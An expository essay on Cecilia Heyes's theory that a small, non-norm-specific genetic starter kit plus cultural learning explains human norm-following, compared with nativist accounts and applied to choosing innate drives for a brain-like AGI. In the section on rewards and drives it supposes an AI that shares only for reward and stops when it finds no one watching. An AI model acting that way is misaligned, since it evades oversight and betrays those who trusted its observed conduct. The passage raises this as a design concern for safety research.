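# The small genetic starter kit for human norm-following, and whether it could specify an AGI's innate drives

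## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Every human society that anthropologists have described has norms, which are standards of behaviour that a group approves and upholds, whether or not anyone has stated them. Some are written into law, such as which side of the road to drive on, while others, such as how long to hold a superior's gaze, are hard for most people to put into words. Children pick up the norms of whatever group they grow up in, and scholars disagree about how much of that ability comes from their genes. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, thinks genes supply almost nothing specifically for norms. In her account, human newborns have minds much like a chimpanzee's, but they like company more, are drawn to faces and voices, and have more capacity to learn and remember. She calls these genetic differences a starter kit and thinks children get the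 rest from other people. If she is right, the kit might interest designers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across most kinds of mental work, because it would be a short list of what such a machine needs at the start.

Suppose a two-year-old is learning to share her toys. Her father smiles when she hands a block to her cousin and frowns when she snatches it back. She sees another child give away a ball and get a hug for it. Some months later she shares fairly often and protests when her cousin doesn't, and by the time she starts school she can tell you that you're supposed to share. To learn this, she must at least have already liked smiles and disliked frowns, paid more attention to people than to other things, and been able to connect what she did with what came after. She may also have been born with a readiness to notice that sharing is a rule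 here, not just something people do, and with an urge to keep the rule and see others keep it. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, thinks she needs neither that readiness nor that urge. In Heyes's own example, a child starts to share toys because it makes other people smile, and only later understands that they expect it and that their smiles and scoldings depend on what they expect.

### Following a norm

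Most of Heyes's opponents use a definition from the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012). In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, they define a norm as a rule, independent of any law or institution, about what people must, may or must not do. They add that people are intrinsically motivated to comply with norms, meaning that they comply with them as ends in themselves. For example, a traveller might tip in a restaurant she will never visit again, even though she has nothing to gain by it.

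Heyes objects to the word "rule". The clearest examples of rules are spoken or written sentences, so a definition based on rules assumes that people who follow norms have something like sentences in their heads, which research should test. "Standard" can mean what is good or merely what is common, so the definition has to rely on the group's approval to distinguish the two. That approval shows in what the group's members do and say.

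Heyes defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour. Compliance is doing what the group approves and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is responding favourably to others when they do the approved thing and unfavourably when they don't. Commentary is saying what people ought to do. The two-year-old complies when she hands over the block, enforces when she protests at her cousin, and comments when she explains that you're supposed to share. The three depend on each other. A child who wears a hat because everybody does is only conforming, but she is complying with a norm if the people around her also scold those who don't wear one, or say that one should.

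This wording leaves open what internal processes produce the behaviour. Infants and animals can comply with norms and enforce them without language, and experiments have to determine whether anything like a rule underlies what they do. The same is true of machines.

### Genes, culture and gadgets

A mental process is domain-general if it serves many kinds of task. For example, a child learns that reaching gets her a toy by the same process through which she learns which foods taste good and which dogs bite. A domain-specific process does one kind of job, such as handling norms. Heyes opposes innate norm psychology, the view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for acquiring, obeying and enforcing norms. Its defenders agree with her that children learn the *content* of norms, such as a rule about wearing hats, from others.

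Genetic inheritance passes information from parents to children in DNA. Cultural inheritance passes it through social interaction, not only with parents but also with teachers, neighbours and friends of the same age. Much of this happens through cultural learning, a distinctively human kind of social learning. Rats can learn by watching other rats, but in cultural learning, as Heyes uses the term, what the learner gets depends on what the other person knows as well as on what that person does.

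Most people accept that beliefs and skills are inherited culturally. Heyes makes the stronger claim that ways of thinking are too. A cognitive gadget is a specialised mental mechanism that a child builds through social interaction and that cultural rather than genetic selection has shaped. By cultural selection she means that some variants of a mechanism spread because the people who had them passed them on to more learners, so that they "had more students, not just more babies" (Heyes, 2019, *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*).

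Reading is a clear example of culture shaping the brain. Skilled readers have brain mechanisms dedicated to turning print into speech and meaning. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved for reading, so culture must have adapted these mechanisms to the task. Heyes remarks that no one plants a "reading chip" in a child's brain; years of demonstration, instruction, correction and encouragement gradually bring the child's mind into line with the minds of the readers around her.

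Reading shows that a mechanism can be specialised without being genetic, so finding that adults have dedicated machinery for thinking about norms would not show that they were born with it. It also shows that a very important human trait can come from culture. But it leaves open whether norm psychology is a gadget too. Reading is too recent for genes to have adapted to it, and we can't make that argument about norms. Sripada and Stich point out that hunter-gatherers and culturally isolated groups have elaborate norms, and that nothing suggests norms began in one society and spread. If norms are very old, genes have had time to adapt to them.

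Heyes labels the adaptations that the two camps propose "Big Special" and "Small Ordinary." Big Special adaptations are complex, uniquely human mechanisms dedicated to one kind of input. Small Ordinary adaptations are changes of degree in mechanisms that other animals also have. She thinks the human genetic contribution to norm-following is entirely Small Ordinary.

### Rewards and drives, in children and machines

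Reinforcement learning is learning to repeat actions that are followed by reward and to avoid those followed by punishment. Animals and many computer programs learn this way. In a program, the programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that happens to the agent, such as plus one for reaching the charger and minus five for hitting a wall. The agent then learns whatever behaviour makes the total large over time. In the usual formula the total is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula doesn't specify how to reach the charger, so the agent has to find that out.

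An innate drive, such as hunger, is the counterpart in an animal. It is a built-in rule that makes some events rewarding or aversive before any learning. Other events can become rewarding through conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes with a reward grows rewarding in itself. For example, an infant who has often eaten while watching others eat may come to enjoy the sight of others eating. This makes it hard to tell from a child's behaviour which of her pleasures are built in. She may like smiles because evolution made them pleasant, or because they have often come with food and warmth.

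A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical machine that would learn and choose by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked on how one might be made safe. Its designer would have to decide what to put in the reward function and what to leave to learning, and humans are the only known example of such a division producing a creature that follows norms. If Heyes is right, a few general drives and a strong learning system might be enough, provided that the machine also has something like a human upbringing. Much of its norm-following would then come from the upbringing rather than the code. If her opponents are right, a machine with only those general drives would lack an innate component that every human child has.

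A machine that has learned to share because people reward it could stop as soon as it finds that no one can see. Sripada and Stich hold that people follow norms even when they are very unlikely to be caught breaking them, and attribute this to machinery specialised for norms. Heyes accepts that people follow norms for their own sake but thinks conditioned reinforcement can explain it, because sharing itself comes to feel good after others have smiled at it often enough. It matters a great deal to a designer whether ordinary learning produces this motive or the designer has to build it in.

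Heyes writes that people acting on the general processes alone will comply with and enforce any behaviour that is common and has lately turned out well for them, whether or not it serves them or their society in the long run. A small kit would therefore make people follow norms, but not necessarily good ones.

### The poverty-wealth test

The usual evidence for an innate norm psychology is universality, importance, early appearance and intrinsic motivation. Heyes objects that no one has explained why any of these points to genes, and she proposes a test of whether each one does. Her test extends an argument that the linguist Noam Chomsky made about grammar in 1965. If children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the speech around them, that knowledge must come from somewhere else, probably their genes.

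The test first compares a child's ability with the information available in her surroundings. Too little information to explain the ability is called "poverty of the stimulus" and counts in favour of genes, while enough information is called "wealth" and counts in favour of learning. Where there is wealth, the next step depends on what the ability varies with. If it varies with what the child can pick up by her own efforts, or by the simple social learning that many animals share, the evidence favours individual learning, which Heyes calls nurture. If it varies with longer-standing features of the society, or with things a child can get only through cultural learning, the evidence favours culture.

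If children began to share and to scold hoarders even though their elders had never shared, praised sharing or mentioned it, that would be a case of poverty of the stimulus. If children shared in proportion to how often people had smiled at them for sharing, that would point to nurture. If they came to reason about sharing in the terms used by the adults who talk with them, such as fairness in one place and duty to elders in another, that would point to culture. Experimenters can sometimes test this directly by training children and seeing what changes. More often they have to compare children of different ages, individuals or groups within a society, whole societies, or species.

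Much of the usual evidence for innateness then looks weaker. The fact that all societies have norms supports a genetic explanation only if there is reason to think that separate societies, facing the same problems of living together, would not have developed norms independently. Early appearance supports one only if the child had no chance to learn beforehand, and adults unintentionally reveal a lot through angry faces and stray remarks. The importance of norm-following is not evidence that it is innate, since reading is also important and has to be learned. Intrinsic motivation to follow norms is not evidence either, if that motivation can be learned.

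Sripada and Stich's inference from universality looks weak by this measure. They write that the universal and ancient presence of norms "suggests" innate mechanisms because such mechanisms would help to explain it. That is true, but other things would also help to explain it.

The test has weaknesses too. How much information is enough depends on how good the learner is, so two researchers who disagree about the power of general learning can look at the same nursery and disagree about whether it provides enough. A rich environment also doesn't prove that the child made use of it. And comparisons within families mix up genes with upbringing. Heyes cites a study in which English-speaking children who used more auxiliary modal verbs (words like "must" and "should") had parents who used more of them. Parents pass on both their genes and their way of talking, so this correlation can't separate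 the two. Her comparison between societies is harder to dismiss. Children in China showed indirect reciprocity, a preference for helping those they had seen help others, at age three, and children in Germany at five. Heyes calls for a new kind of behavioural genetics that would measure children's opportunities to learn as carefully as their genes.

### Where the idea comes from

The name "norm psychology" comes from a 2006 chapter by Sripada and Stich, which also sketched the inherited mechanisms. Heyes still regards the chapter as the clearest statement of the view she rejects, and she says that most of the field works within that view. Her own alternative began as a general theory of the human mind. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argued through four case studies that distinctively human abilities such as imitation, mindreading (the ascription of thoughts and feelings to others) and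 language are gadgets, and her précis of the book lists morality among the candidates. She turned to norms at length in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (published online in July 2023 and in print in 2024), where she complains that the two camps hardly read each other's work and that nobody was testing their theories against one another.

Others have since taken up the account. In *Gadgets Meet Artefacts*, Pain (2023) thinks that a model published by the philosopher Jonathan Birch in 2021 gives the right picture of how cognitive gadgets evolved. In that model, standards of correct performance in manual skills might have gradually grown, through explicit standards of teaching, into richer notions such as fairness and shame. In *Norm Psychology in the Digital Age*, Brady and Crockett (2024) apply Heyes's model to social media and conclude that people alive today have substantially more control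 over how later generations think about norms than the nativist view allows. The dispute remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020, revised February 2025) still lists the choice between innate, specialised adaptations and general processes as one of four main points on which theories divide.

The phrase "starter kit" seems to come partly from Uta Frith, a psychologist known for her work on autism. When Heyes calls the kit "not norm-specific", she cites Frith's 2001 article on "mind blindness" in autism. Frith's web page, *Why study autism and dyslexia?*, uses the similar term "start-up kits" for things in the brain and mind that make learning almost effortless and are sometimes faulty or missing. Each of Frith's kits does a particular job, and the one she thinks fails in autism is an intuitive grasp of other people's mental states.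 Heyes attributes that kind of ability to culture rather than genes, so a reader who takes "starter kit" to mean a set of specialised tools has Frith's meaning in mind, not Heyes's.

### Three questions

Whether a small kit could do for a machine what Heyes thinks it does for a child depends on three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't imply yes to the others.

For the kit's parts to exist as she describes them, each has to come from the genes, and the adjustments she takes to be human have to be missing or weaker in other apes.

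Someone could accept every item in the kit and still doubt that the kit is enough, even given a culture, because they think a child with nothing more would never get from liking smiles to caring about rules. Heyes grants that computer models show only that general learning could produce norm-following, not that it does so in children.

Building the starter kit into a machine would take more detail than Heyes gives. "Greater sensitivity to social rewards" describes the direction in which people differ from chimpanzees, but a programmer also has to know which events count as social rewards, how the machine should recognise them, and how heavily to weigh them against its other goals. Heyes didn't need to specify these settings because she was explaining norm-following in children, who already have them.

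## The case for a small genetic kit

The starter kit is small only in the sense that it differs little from an ape's. Heyes calls the human genetic endowment as a whole extensive, and her précis of *Cognitive Gadgets* has the fullest list of the differences.

### The parts of the kit

People are more tolerant of one another, meaning less aggressive, than their primate ancestors were. This tolerance helps a child learn by letting her get close to many adults besides her mother, any of whom may know something useful.

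People also want company more, which Heyes describes as a greater inclination to seek and value social rewards, such as smiles and attention. She also describes it more exactly as an inborn tendency to enjoy events that one's own actions predict or control. For a baby, most of these events come from other people. A baby coos, her father coos back, and she likes having made it happen. Heyes cites the same 1997 study of newborns when she later writes of "greater sensitivity to social rewards", so she seems to mean the same thing by both descriptions. But they aren't equivalent. A baby born liking smiles and a baby born liking to get a response would both learn to seek smiles from a responsive father, but only the first would enjoy a smile she had done nothing to cause.

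The kit also includes biases in attention. Newborns look longer at a triangle of dark blobs arranged like a face than at the same blobs upside down, and they prefer speech to similar artificial sounds. Heyes thinks the genetic contribution to attention ends about there. Older babies look where an adult is looking, and she thinks reinforcement learning can produce this from the preference for faces, because when an adult catches a baby's eye and then looks away, there tends to be something interesting where the adult is looking.

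Associative learning means linking events that go together, and it includes learning from reward. It is very old, and researchers have found it in every animal group they have checked. Heyes sees no sign that its basic workings changed in the human lineage, but she thinks humans probably form associations faster than other apes, learn more of them at once, and more readily tie them to a particular setting. Tying associations to settings lets a child learn that shouting is fine in the garden but not at her grandmother's table.

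The list ends with executive function, which covers holding back impulses, keeping several things in mind (working memory) and switching between tasks. Much of the human advantage here comes from upbringing and schooling, but Heyes thinks genes account for some of it. Her article on norms gives a shorter list, which includes larger capacities "to learn and remember" but doesn't name self-control. Norm-following seems to need the longer list, because a child who can't stop herself from grabbing will find it hard to share.

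Imitation, mindreading and language are not in the kit, although many theorists of cultural learning assume that children need some of them to learn from others at all. Nor is the simplest form of empathy, catching another person's emotion. Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, argues that babies learn to cry at the sound of crying because they have heard their own cries while distressed. Newborns cry more at a recording of themselves than at a recording of another newborn, which would be odd if they had evolved to respond to other people's distress. In another experiment, adults saw someone smile while they themselves grimaced, or the reverse, only 16 times, and afterwards they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile. This second result shows that experience can quickly change the response, but not that the response was missing at birth, so the crying result is better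 evidence for her view.

### Why no part of it is for norms

Everything on this list would still be useful to a child born into a world without norms. Liking company and watching faces would help her learn which berries to eat, what words mean and how to tie a knot. This is why Heyes says the kit isn't norm-specific. Sripada and Stich, by contrast, propose an inherited mechanism that picks out norm-related behaviour, works out the norm and stores it in a kind of database. In their account, another mechanism uses the stored norms to produce motives to obey and to punish.

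Fear of snakes is a good example of what Heyes means by a Small Ordinary change. People learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, and many psychologists have taken this as evidence of a special mechanism for learning about dangerous animals. After reviewing fifty years of this research, Heyes concludes instead that snakes attract attention, which gives them privileged access to the ordinary learning process. That process treats snakes and flowers alike; for example, fear of snakes fades at the same rate as learning about harmless things. She compares what evolution changed to a computer's scanner and printer, which handle input and output, rather than to the part that draws inferences. On her account, the preference for faces is the same sort of change.

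In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a reply to her commentators, Heyes (2022) explained that "domain-general" refers to the computation and not to its place in the brain. Learning about people and learning about food may use partly different brain areas and still follow the same steps. This makes the claim harder to refute with a brain scan, since a region active only in social learning wouldn't count against it.

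Someone could reject the idea of genes for norms and still think the kit contains more than Heyes allows. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that children inherit an ability to share intentions and perceptions with other people, and that this ability makes culture possible. In *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of Heyes's book, the anthropologist Stanford (2019) notes that Tomasello starts from an already complex ability, while Heyes tries to build complex abilities out of simple mechanisms. She therefore has to explain how a child could get from those mechanisms to norms.

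### Learning to comply

On Heyes's account, children first learn to comply with norms, begin to enforce them soon afterwards, and only later talk and think about them as rules.

The two-year-old who was learning to share with her cousin has to learn to treat many different movements as one kind of action. Handing over a block, rolling a ball across the floor and holding out a biscuit don't look alike, but she comes to group them as giving, just as she groups various stretches and lunges as reaching. She also learns what usually follows each kind of action, often a toy for reaching and a hug for giving. She can learn all this without the idea that giving is right.

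A child can learn from the hugs other children get as well as from her own. If she has often felt pleased while seeing others pleased, watching another child get a hug will have become rewarding through conditioned reinforcement, and she will be more likely to do what that child did. Rats and birds also learn from one another this way.

Adults can pass a norm on to a child without intending to teach it. Heyes writes of norms "leaking" from the people who hold them, and gives the example of Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders. Suppose a girl guesses that she should bow to anyone bigger than herself. She bows to a tall boy of her own age and the adults look away. She bows to her tiny grandmother and they look pleased. They are pleased because they accept the norm, so she can learn it from their reactions even if she never wonders what their faces mean. She learns through a process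 that owes little or nothing to culture, but what she learns comes from other people.

### When the smiles stop

A standard formula for reinforcement learning makes the process easier to examine. Heyes isn't committed to any one model, so the formula is only an illustration. Let *V* be the reward the child expects from sharing, which starts at 0. Let *r* be 1 if someone smiles when she shares and 0 if nobody does. After each occasion she moves *V* part of the way towards what happened:

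*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The number α sets how fast she learns. With α = 0.2, the first smile raises *V* from 0 to 0.2 and the second raises it to 0.36. If nobody smiles the third time, *V* falls to about 0.29. If people smile on 80% of occasions, *V* will average about 0.54 after five occasions and 0.71 after ten, and it will keep rising towards 0.8.

If the smiles then stop, each unrewarded occasion multiplies *V* by 0.8, so after ten occasions *V* has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.09. A child who shared only because of *V* would have almost no reason left to share.

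Ho, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman raised this problem in 2017 with the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing. If the praise were just a reward to her, they argued, she would lose the motive to share once he was no longer around. They concluded that she must understand the praise as a message about what is right. Heyes disagrees, citing rats and pigeons, which often keep doing what an experimenter used to reward long after the rewards stop. Nobody thinks these animals understand the rewards as messages.

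She points out that animals rewarded only now and then keep going longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. A father isn't always in the room, so his daughter's sharing will have been rewarded only occasionally and should last. The formula doesn't reproduce this effect. After ten unrewarded occasions, *V* drops from 1 to 0.11 for a child who always got a smile, and to 0.09 for the child who got smiles 80% of the time, so the formula predicts that the partly rewarded child will give up slightly sooner. A better model would need to represent how sure the child is that the smiles have ended, since a child who is used to gaps will take longer to notice a permanent one.

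Conditioned reinforcement also delays the loss of sharing's value, though it doesn't prevent it. The playmates who get the toys look eager, and if their eagerness has often come just before the father's smile, the daughter will have come to enjoy it for itself. Suppose this enjoyment starts at 0.8 and fades by the same formula now that no smile follows. After ten occasions sharing will still be worth about 0.30 instead of 0.09, but after twenty it will be worth about 0.06.

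New smiles would prevent this, and Heyes thinks they may be the most important part of the answer. In a group that values sharing, many people besides the father will nod, smile or pat the child when they see her playing nicely. If they do so on only three occasions in ten, *V* settles at around 0.3 and stays there. On this view, the norm survives the father's absence because other people were encouraging it too. The same reasoning applies to a traveller who tips in a restaurant he will never visit again, since he has probably tipped in many others where the waiter was pleased.

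Heyes later added habit. She imagines Victorian children whom adults rewarded for standing when an adult entered the room and punished for staying seated. After enough repetitions, an adult's arrival alone would make them stand, whatever consequences they expected, so a fall in *V* would not change their behavior. They would also have trouble stopping if told to.

Heyes uses the same example to explain how a child could come to follow a norm for its own sake. Smiles and attention have so often accompanied standing up when an adult comes in that the sensation of standing up becomes pleasant in itself, and the child now stands because she enjoys it. But this pleasure is learned, so it should fade, like the pleasure in the playmates' eagerness, unless something renews it. Heyes accepts much of this, writing that habit and learned enjoyment create only "some inertia" and that at this level new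 experience continually revises what people do.

A girl who has learned to hand over blocks may still refuse to get off the swing. Heyes grants that a tendency to share toys isn't a general norm of sharing, and that children may need something more sophisticated to learn general norms.

### Enforcing without meaning to

Children start to enforce norms early, and Heyes thinks much of this enforcement is very simple. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, even when it has never brought them a reward. Unexpected events arouse them, usually unpleasantly. Behaviour that a group approves of is usually common in that group, so a child who sees it feels comfortable and is friendlier to whoever is doing it. When a cousin does something strange with his soup, she feels uneasy and is less friendly to him.

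The child's friendliness rewards him and her unfriendliness punishes him, so this counts as enforcement under Heyes's behavioural definition. But she doesn't classify what he did as wrong, and she isn't trying to change him. She has only registered how often, and how recently, she has seen such a thing in similar circumstances. Heyes cites experiments in which people put in a happy mood by a video gave away more money and punished less than people angered by a video, although the videos had nothing to do with the money. Many animals also become aggressive when they are in pain or too hot. An unpleasant feeling from any source makes people and animals more ready to attack.

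Ordinary reward learning adds to this. A toddler can learn that shouting "Stop!" makes a person stop, just as she can learn that pressing a button makes a toy move. If the person was doing something adults call naughty, the adults may smile at her for objecting, and she will object more next time. Heyes interprets experiments on "normative protest" this way. In these experiments, small children object when a puppet plays a game differently from an adult.

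An awkward consequence of this account is that a preference for the familiar should make a child dislike unusual kindness as much as unusual rudeness. She has other reasons to welcome kindness toward herself, since it often brings her something nice, but she should feel some of the same unease when she watches a stranger being oddly generous to another stranger. This could be a useful test of the account, because someone who thinks children inherit a sense of what norms are for would expect them to react differently to unusual kindness and unusual rudeness.

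### Thinking in rules

Nothing described so far enables a child to say what anyone ought to do. According to Heyes, that ability begins when the child starts to represent what other people expect her to do as well as what they do. It becomes more influential in middle childhood and isn't complete until adulthood. Psychologists call it deontic reasoning, or reasoning about what is required, allowed or forbidden.

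People can represent an expectation in two ways. They can attribute it to someone, which takes mindreading, as when the girl thinks that her father wants her to share. Or they can attach it to a situation, as when she thinks that at nursery you take turns. Heyes thinks that all societies use both ways but in very different proportions. In one common test of mindreading, a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Children in the United States typically pass at four or five, whereas 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds from the island of Nguna in Vanuatu failed. Japanese children who take the test are more likely than children in Europe and North America to explain their answers by rules and circumstances, and less likely to mention thoughts. If adults in different societies think about norms with different tools, it is harder to suppose that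 everyone inherits the same ones.

Heyes holds that the ingredients of this thinking are themselves mostly cultural. For mindreading, she relies partly on a comparison of two groups of deaf people in Nicaragua. Some had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it had very few signs for mental states, and others had learned it later, when it had more. The earlier learners were ten years older but did worse on a test of whether they understood that people can have false beliefs. Their extra ten years to work out for themselves how minds function evidently hadn't made up for the lack of conversation about mental states. Heyes also lists causal reasoning among the gadgets, and she thinks children learn from other people the special ways of reasoning with rules about conduct.

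Adults mostly teach these things by talking. Six-year-olds usually can't say what the moral of a story is, but Heyes cites an experiment in which they learned to do so by explaining the story to an adult. She doesn't explain, step by step, how exposure to words such as "must" and "fair" changes a child's thinking. Several commentators complained about this, and Heyes agreed that a mature version of her theory needs to say much more about it. The gap is serious because her theory relies on language to get the child from reacting to smiles to understanding rules.

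The early learning doesn't go away. Heyes argues that a child with no history of sharing and scolding would struggle to understand talk about norms, because it would explain so little in her own life. A rule about helping, for example, makes sense of why she sometimes helps when she doesn't want to. Rules also influence habits. In games where players decide whether to trust a partner, people who already know something about the partner's moral character learn less from what the partner does. With enough practice, following a rule can also become automatic, as driving does. An adult's immediate feeling that doing harm is worse than letting it happen may have begun as a rule somebody taught her.

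### Guilt and shame

According to Heyes, a small child has good and bad bodily feelings of varying strength, but the kit contains no guilt or shame. When the girl keeps her toys to herself, she feels uneasy because she doesn't get the usual smile. The adults around her have names and explanations for this kind of unease that connect it with what she did and what people expected. As she learns to interpret her feelings through these ideas, her unease becomes guilt or shame, and her irritation at a cousin who won't share becomes indignation.

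Once the child has these emotions, she relies less on other people to keep her in line. Heyes calls guilt and shame forms of self-punishment. The child now supplies part of *r* herself, so *V* need not collapse when she is alone. This is Heyes's best answer to why people follow norms when no one is watching. Like the other answers, it depends on culture, because adults who never talked about guilt would presumably not pass it on.

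Birch and another commentator, Jordan Theriault, objected that Heyes had said far too little about how obligation feels. She agreed, explaining that she is a psychologist of thinking and not of feeling. But she also doubts that obligation always has a feeling of its own. An example Birch devised to evoke one gave her only a general sense of conflict, like being unable to decide whether to change queues in the supermarket. She thinks only experiments could show whether her reaction or Birch's is more typical, and they would have to cover more than one culture.

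### Whether the capacity for norms is a gadget

Heyes's précis had counted morality as a gadget, but by the summer of 2019 she was much less sure. She had spent about a year reading moral psychology to settle the question and reported that so far she had failed. She thought part of the trouble was that researchers too readily treated early abilities as inborn, and that hardly anyone had recorded what children see and hear at home. She also doubted whether moral thinking has any special machinery and thought it might be ordinary thinking about right and wrong.

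The article on norms argues that the early learning of compliance and enforcement uses processes that many animals have, so it is not a gadget. It does count the later capacity to think in terms of what people ought to do as a gadget, because that capacity is specialised for norms and comes from other people.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny soon raised Heyes's earlier doubt again in a commentary, suggesting that thinking about norms has a distinctive subject but isn't a distinctive way of thinking. Heyes replied that he may be right. Her "hunch" that he isn't rests partly on experiments on how people reason about permissions and obligations, which she admits haven't settled the question, and partly on a comparison with literacy. Just as literate people can both read and write, people who understand norms can both recognise and produce normative behaviour. Both abilities take long effort to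 acquire, then become automatic and hard to switch off. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because many skills become automatic with practice and not all of them involve a special kind of reasoning.

The outcome of this argument matters little for the starter kit. If Sterelny is right, adults have no specialised machinery for norms from either source, and the genes still supply only general-purpose parts.

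### Where the first norms came from

Every step of this account takes place among people who already have norms. The girl learns to share because her father and his neighbours smile at sharing, and they learned it the same way. A child with the full kit who grew up among people with no norms would have no norms to learn. So Heyes needs to explain how norms started in groups that had only the kit.

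Heyes says that the general processes started normative behaviour in evolution as well as in childhood, and her account of early enforcement suggests how. Suppose that most members of a band wash their roots in the river before eating them, perhaps only because they camp beside it. Everyone is used to seeing roots washed, so someone who eats a dirty one makes the others slightly uneasy. They are a little colder towards him, and he starts washing his. As washing becomes more common, not washing seems stranger. The band now has compliance and enforcement without anyone having had to think that roots ought to be clean, and Heyes holds that the two together are enough for normativity in its simplest form.

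She accepts that other animals could have norms of this kind. If newcomers to a troop of vervet monkeys adopted the local diet because residents rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else, she would call the newcomers' behaviour normative. They are known to adopt the diet, but whether residents enforce it is still an open question.

Enforcement of this kind would preserve whatever happened to be common, so it is a poor explanation of why so many societies have norms about sharing, helping and not killing. Heyes answers, as she does to the argument from universality, that separate societies solved the same problems independently. She points out that their solutions are only roughly similar, since societies differ widely in whom they expect people to help and how much violence they tolerate. She also relies on selection between groups, in which groups whose ways of thinking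 about norms helped them cooperate passed those ways on to more learners. She agrees with her commentators that explaining why particular norms arise and survive would require a group's ecology, history and institutions as well as the psychology of individuals.

Thinking in rules must have come later, though Heyes is less definite about when. She suggests that climate-driven population changes around 250,000 years ago started the cultural evolution of distinctively human ways of thinking. By then, she says, the kit had been supporting cooperation and simple stone tools for millions of years. Pain used stone tools to estimate when people first began to comment on one another's behaviour, following Birch's idea that norms grew out of standards for toolmaking. Heyes reports his estimate that a norm gadget appeared between 1.7 million and 300,000 years ago, which would be before she thinks gadgets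 began. She is drawn to the link with toolmaking and suggests that practical skill may be another ingredient of explicit thought about norms. But she isn't sure that an early date would favour either genes or culture, because either could have produced the ability by then.

Her dates are not entirely consistent either. Some of the most striking evidence she cites for greater tolerance in humans is a change in skull shape during the last 200,000 years. If that change reflects a fall in aggression, at least one part of the kit was still developing after culture had begun to build on it.

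## The case for an inherited psychology of norms

If human temperament was still evolving genetically while culture was already shaping how people lived together, genes could have adapted to norms too. Most of Heyes's opponents think they did, and that every child therefore inherits mechanisms for learning norms and acting on them.

### A norm detector and a store of rules

Sripada and Stich propose two mechanisms. One, the acquisition mechanism, picks up signs that a norm exists, infers what the norm requires and passes the result to the other. Stich later described its job as finding the norms whose violation usually brings punishment. Suppose a girl sees her aunt scold a boy at a family dinner. The mechanism would treat the scolding as a sign of a norm but would still have to work out which one. The boy may have started eating before his grandfather, used the wrong hand or taken too much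 food.

The execution mechanism stores the norms it receives in a database. It checks which of them apply to the present situation and to whom, and it motivates the person to obey them and to punish anyone who doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm in this model becomes motivating just by entering the database, much as anything that triggers the disgust system becomes something to avoid. Once the girl has worked out that children wait for their grandfather, she wants to wait, without needing hugs as a reward, and it annoys her when her cousin doesn't wait.

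Much of this happens automatically in the model, partly independently of beliefs and deliberate reasoning. That would explain why a man who sincerely rejects sexist norms might still feel uneasy when a woman breaks one. Heyes can explain his unease too, since on her account habits and feelings from childhood survive later changes of mind. The model adds four things to her starter kit: a detector for norms, a way of inferring their content, a store for them, and a built-in connection from that store to motives. It doesn't add emotions specific to norms, since Sripada and Stich suppose that punishment is driven by anger, contempt and disgust, which people also feel about many other things.

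Two of the commentators on the article, Westra and Evans, agreed that research should start from behaviour, but asked what a person could be complying with if not a stored rule. Heyes answered that compliance is whatever part of a person's behaviour other people's reactions keep going. She warned against assuming that a group has a rule against spitting because each member has a copy of that rule in his head.

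Evidence about how people judge what is normal is more of a problem for the model. In one experiment that Heyes cites, adults saw various lengths of an invented hunting tool, the stagnar, and learned how good each one was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar reflected both which lengths were common and which were good. In a survey of 30 European countries, people's ratings of how common a questionable act was, such as paying cash to avoid tax, rose with their ratings of how justifiable it was. If a dedicated mechanism stored only what a group approves, how common something is should not influence adults' considered judgements this much.

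### How norms could have changed genes

Chudek and Henrich's 2011 paper *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* sets out how culture could have driven the genetic evolution of a psychology of norms. Within the last two million years, our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge too complex for one person to devise in a lifetime. People whose brains were better at acquiring and storing this knowledge then had an advantage, as did people who chose well whom to learn from, for example by copying the successful or the majority.

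Copying made the members of a group more alike, which gave them more opportunities to coordinate, such as gathering at the same place each season or using the same gesture for a viper. Anyone who did things differently lost out, so selection favoured people who quickly recognised what most of their group did and were disposed to adopt it, and even to want to do it for its own sake.

Groups later developed ways to penalize people who broke with custom, such as bad reputations and punishment. Suppose a band digs a well. Each digger spends effort worth *c*, and everyone, digger or not, gets the same benefit *B* from the water. A digger ends up with *B* − *c* and a shirker with *B*, so shirkers do better. If the others then make each shirker lose *d*, perhaps by refusing to share meat with him, he ends up with *B* − *d*, and diggers do better whenever *d* is larger than *c*. *B* makes no difference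 to this comparison, so the same penalty would keep the band digging even if the holes were useless.

Chudek and Henrich conclude that whatever sustains cooperation in this way can sustain any equally burdensome custom. Each person therefore benefited from knowing and following the local customs, whether or not those customs were sensible. On their account, this pressure led people to notice and condemn violations, to avoid violations out of shame, to make amends out of guilt, and to champion norms out of pride. Heyes thinks that children learn guilt and shame from the adults around them, so Chudek and Henrich's theory would make her genetic starter kit considerably larger.

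Enforcement can preserve useless customs, so it can't by itself explain why so many norms are cooperative. Chudek and Henrich explain this by competition between groups, in which those with more cooperative norms win wars, grow faster, or attract migrants and imitators. That process is cultural, and Heyes also relies on selection between groups.

The coordination stage also helps with the stagnars and the tax-dodgers. Heyes anticipates the nativist reply that the norm detector evolved to err on the side of treating common behaviour as required, and calls it a "fudge" unless someone specifies the ancestral conditions in which the error was an advantage. Chudek and Henrich supply such conditions, since on their account doing what most people did was an advantage before anyone enforced it. But copying the majority is thought to influence all social learning, so a norm mechanism that depends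 on it is less specialised than the one Sripada and Stich described.

The larger weakness of the evolutionary argument is that it shows what would have been useful but not how evolution supplied it. A woman with a better memory and a stronger liking for approval would also have learned her group's customs sooner and kept them more faithfully, so the same pressure would have favoured her. Heyes accepts evolutionary changes of this kind.

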